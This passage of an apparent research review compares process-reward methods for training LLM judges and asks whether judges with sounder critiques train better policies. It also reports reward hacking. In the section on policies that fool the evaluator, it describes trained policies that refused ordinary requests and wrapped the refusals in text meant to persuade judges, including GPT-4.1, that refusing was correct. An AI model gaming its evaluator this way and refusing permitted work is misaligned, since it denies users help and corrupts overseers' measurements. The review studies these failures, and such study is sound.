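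Researchers could find out what a process reward changes by running these tests on two judges that differ only in whether they were trained with one. Swapping irrelevant labels would be an easy first test. If the process reward improved the judge's decisions, its verdicts should shift less than the other judge's. If it only improved the wording, the verdicts would shift just as much, but the critiques would mention the labels less often.

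## Whether better-reasoned judges train better models

In reinforcement learning, the policy receives only a reward based on the judge's verdict, so better critiques can help it only by leading to better verdicts. Benchmarks measure the accuracy of verdicts on a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains, so two judges with the same benchmark accuracy could train very different policies.

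The judge in the earlier length example was right 85% of the time because it reasoned soundly on half of its pairs and picked the longer answer on the rest. A second judge could reach the same accuracy by reasoning soundly on 70% of its pairs and guessing on the rest. A policy trained with the first judge soon learns to pad its answers. Once length is unrelated to quality, the first judge's accuracy falls to 75%, and if padding makes the longer answer the correct choice only 30% of the time, it falls to 65%. The second judge's accuracy stays at 85% in both cases.

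### Two judges with equal accuracy

Lai and colleagues found a real pair like this. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ by at most 0.6 points in accuracy on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, but far more of RRM-32B's correct verdicts come with unsound critiques. They used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. To limit padding, they counted an answer as a loss if it was longer than the other by more than a set limit, which was between 40% and 60%.

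The reward rose steadily under both judges. The policy's average score on outside benchmarks also kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but it collapsed with RRM-32B, so the policy had learned to earn high rewards from that judge without writing better answers. This fits the theory, but the two judges also differ in size and training, and either difference could have made RRM-32B easier to exploit.

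Lai and colleagues then compared more judges. On HelpSteer3, the average score of the resulting policies had a correlation of 0.947 with the judges' F-Score, which counts only correct verdicts with sound critiques, and 0.366 with their accuracy. The other two datasets gave similar results.

These correlations appear to be based on seven judges. Lai and colleagues trained four of them, and two more are the Qwen3 models that those four started from. The seventh, RRM-32B, is the only one from outside this group. The paper doesn't report the average score of the policy trained with it, but a value of about 54.8 reproduces five of the six published correlations. Without RRM-32B, the HelpSteer3 correlations become 0.90 for the F-Score and 0.81 for accuracy, so the evidence that accuracy is a poor predictor comes almost entirely from one judge. Even with all seven, the 95% confidence intervals are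 wide, roughly 0.68 to 0.99 for the F-Score and −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy.

One of the seven also fits the pattern badly. Outcome-only training lowered the 14B judge's F-Score on HelpSteer3 by 4.4 points. On the fitted line, that corresponds to a drop of about 1.2 points in its policy's score, but the policy scored 0.3 points higher.

### What R-Align's policies gained

The policies were tested on eight benchmarks. A program can check the answers on five: two years of the AIME mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions, coding problems and precise instructions. LLM judges score the other three, which cover conversation and open-ended requests. The table averages the published scores within each group.

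| Judge that trained the policy | Five checkable tests | Three LLM-judged tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome only | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome only | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

R-Align's judges trained better policies than the outcome-only judges did, both on checkable tests and on tests scored by other LLM judges. But all six policies averaged lower than the starting policy on the checkable tests. The best one, trained with the 14B R-Align judge, fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points on each of the five and improved only on the tests scored by LLM judges. Some loss is unsurprising, since the training prompts came from everyday conversations with chatbots.

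The two trained 8B judges provide the best evidence that critique quality matters. They started from the same model, learned from the same pairs, and differ by at most 0.6 points in accuracy on any of the three datasets. R-Align's F-Score on HelpSteer3 was 7.4 points higher, and the policy trained with it averaged 2.1 points higher. However, that policy scored higher on only six of the eight tests and was more than three points lower on each of the other two. Only one policy was trained with each judge, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference would remain in a second run.

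### The other process rewards

The tests of the other three methods are less extensive. All of them use Arena-Hard v2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with another model's on hard prompts and creative writing.

Wang and colleagues tested RC-GRPO, which multiplies the outcome reward by a score for matching human reasons. They gave a 30-billion-parameter base model basic training in following instructions, then trained it further with either judge.

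| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.61% | 41.12% |
| Trained with the outcome-only judge | 19.10% | 62.00% |
| Trained with the RC-GRPO judge | 21.22% | 69.08% |

The gain in creative writing is well outside the confidence intervals, but the intervals for hard prompts overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing prompts contain implicit constraints, such as required elements and word limits, which a careless judge doesn't enforce. That's plausible, though they don't count how often the stories met such constraints.

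Wang and colleagues tested RM-NLHF, which adds a bonus for resembling a human critique, by comparing two policies. Both were 7-billion-parameter models trained for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts. Four evaluators chose between the two models' answers.

| Evaluator | RM-NLHF policy wins | Outcome-only policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% |
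| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| **Average** | **52.3%** | **39.4%** |

All four judges preferred the RM-NLHF policy, by margins ranging from about 5 to 23 points. LLM judges often favor longer responses, but that bias is less likely to explain the result because this policy wrote shorter responses than its rival during training.

Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH, which scores critiques against generated rubrics, with all three alternatives. They used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. They tested the trained policies on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2; AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts an LLM judge's preferences for length; and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions.

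| Judge that trained the policy | Judge's accuracy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.60% | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.21% | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| Outcome only | 67.44% | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32% | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

On IFEval, EnGRICH's policy improved on the starting policy, while every other policy got worse. The improvement is valuable because IFEval scores don't depend on an LLM's opinion, but it is small. Of the 541 prompts, EnGRICH's policy followed the instructions in only 12 more than before training and 18 more than the policy trained with the outcome-only judge.

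The results for the two older methods are less encouraging. The policy trained with the RC-GRPO judge did slightly worse than the outcome-only one on all three tests, although that judge had been trained on only a fifth of the data. RM-NLHF's policy was about level with the outcome-only one. EnGRICH's policy may have succeeded simply because its judge was clearly the most accurate. On AlpacaEval 2, the policies rank in exactly the same order as their judges do by accuracy.

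### Policies that fool the evaluator

The reliance on LLM evaluators is a serious weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated one model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges on its scores, used those judges to train policies, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

Judges that gave a score without reasoning led to the usual reward hacking. The policies eventually earned almost the maximum reward from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger judges only delayed this. Judges that reasoned first seemed to solve the problem, because the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with the reward.

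When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive both judges. One policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, refused ordinary requests and surrounded its refusals with text intended to convince a judge that refusing was correct. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this trick did not stop it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had not been used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the policy scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard v2's creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

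A high score on Arena-Hard v2 is therefore weak evidence of good writing, and the evidence for all four process rewards relies on that benchmark to some extent. The policies in those studies probably did not use the same trick. The deceptive policies improved slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores jumped, whereas the RM-NLHF and EnGRICH policies trained for only 100 steps. A policy that refused most requests would also have done badly on IFEval or a mathematics test. But milder forms of flattery could still account for some of the gains, and having people read a sample of answers would be a better check than using another LLM evaluator.

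### Does reasoning make a judge a better trainer?

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues trained all their story judges on labels from a 32-billion-parameter reference judge. Some were "thinking" judges, which wrote out their reasoning and learned from an outcome reward, while others were "answer-only" judges, which learned to give the verdict directly. The thinking judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

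The smaller judges then trained policies. Each policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and the update raised that story's probability relative to the other's. The reference judge rated the policies at their peaks, and the answer-only judge had trained the better one in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. A more accurate judge could train a worse policy even when both judges came from the same training run. A thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

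The two studies' results are more consistent than they first appear. Liu and colleagues' successful judges had first imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When reasoning judges learned only from rewards for their scores, as Raychev and colleagues' did, the policies exploited them much as they exploited judges without reasoning. Two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but only the one that had imitated its reasoning trained policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly.

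Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that training on verdicts alone produces reasoning that works on familiar answers and fails on new ones, and both results fit this hypothesis. But neither study measured whether the judges' reasons were sound, and Raychev and colleagues changed the training method and the format at the same time.

Another possible explanation is that the winning judges were the most similar to the evaluator. gpt-oss-120b reasons before it scores, and judges that had copied its reasoning did better. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge answers directly, and so did their winning judges. When they had a different model compare the best policies in two of the settings, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. R-Align could benefit from a similar effect if the models that score its policies have similar preferences to Gemini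 3 Pro, which wrote its reference critiques.

Liu and colleagues also gave rubrics to a trained 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason. The rubrics, which gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt, raised the judge's agreement on a fixed test from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above the 89.3 of their best reasoning judge. Policies still learned to exploit the judge that used them. This doesn't count directly against EnGRICH, whose finished judge works without rubrics.

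### Using critiques to revise answers

Revision tests critiques more directly than policy training does, because another model acts on them. For RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues had a judge pick two answers by a 7-billion-parameter model and critique them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new answer, instructed to make only the changes called for in the critiques. The table also shows the results when the judges picked the best of eight answers.

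| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ (code) | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 62.9% | 77.1% | 3.4% |
| Best of eight, outcome-only judge | 66.0% | 75.0% | 4.3% |
| Best of eight, RM-NLHF judge | 67.6% | 86.0% | 4.6% |
| Revised with outcome-only critiques | 67.0% | 82.3% | 6.6% |
| Revised with RM-NLHF critiques | 68.4% | 87.2% | 7.0% |

RM-NLHF's critiques led to better revisions on all three tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve most of the mathematics problems on its own, so the modest scores suggest it mostly followed the critiques. The largest gap, on HumanEval+, is about 8 of 164 problems. Wang and colleagues used the RM-NLHF judge to choose the starting answers, so those were probably already better than the originals. Much of the improvement over the first row may come from this selection.

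The selection results on code are arguably more impressive. The outcome-only judge did worse as it got more answers to choose from, scoring 76.3% with two, 75.8% with four and 75.0% with eight. All of these are below the average for the original answers, so picking at random would have worked better. The RM-NLHF judge improved from 77.0% to 81.0% to 86.0% over the same range. Unit tests scored the code, so this difference can't have come from an LLM evaluator. This difference shows that the process reward can change a judge's decisions as well as the reasons it gives. On Arena-Hard v2, however, the outcome-only judge was slightly ahead with two or four answers.

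Li and colleagues ran a similar revision test with two weaker editors, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B. With both, EnGRICH's critiques improved answers more than the competing judges' critiques did. A developer who wants feedback for revising answers therefore has a good reason to use a process reward, even if it makes little difference to the verdicts.

### Cause or companion

Most of these comparisons can't show that sound critiques cause better policies, because the process reward usually made the judge's verdicts more accurate too. More accurate verdicts should train a better policy even if the critiques are unsound.

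Better critiques could cause the higher accuracy, if a judge that looks for the deciding point reaches the right verdict more often. In that case, correcting for accuracy would hide part of their benefit. But a process reward also gives the judge a training signal on pairs where all its verdicts are correct, and this extra training might improve its verdicts for other reasons. Developers who only want a better policy may not care which explanation is right, but it matters more to anyone choosing between finished judges by their F-Score.

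The following experiment would help to separate the explanations.

1. Train judges from the same starting model on the same pairs, some with an outcome reward and some with a process reward, and save many intermediate versions.
2. Choose versions with equal accuracy but clearly different shares of sound critiques. The accuracy test should include answers from the policy that they will train, and people should assess the critiques.
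3. Train another judge with the process bonuses shuffled among its correct judgements of each pair. It gets the same amount of reward, but the reward no longer depends on the critique.
4. Train several policies with each judge, and regularly have people label fresh pairs of the policies' answers.
5. Compare the final policies with human readers and with tests that programs can check.

If sound critiques make verdicts harder to exploit, the better-reasoned judge should stay accurate for longer as the policy's answers change, and should train better policies. If critique quality only correlates with accuracy, judges matched in step 2 should train equally good policies. If a judge trained with shuffled bonuses did as well as the one trained with real bonuses, that would suggest the gains came from the extra training signal rather than from better critiques.

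The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. A full run of 1,200 steps with one of Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs. Runs of 100 steps would need about a twelfth of the compute, but they could end before the policy has learned to exploit either judge.
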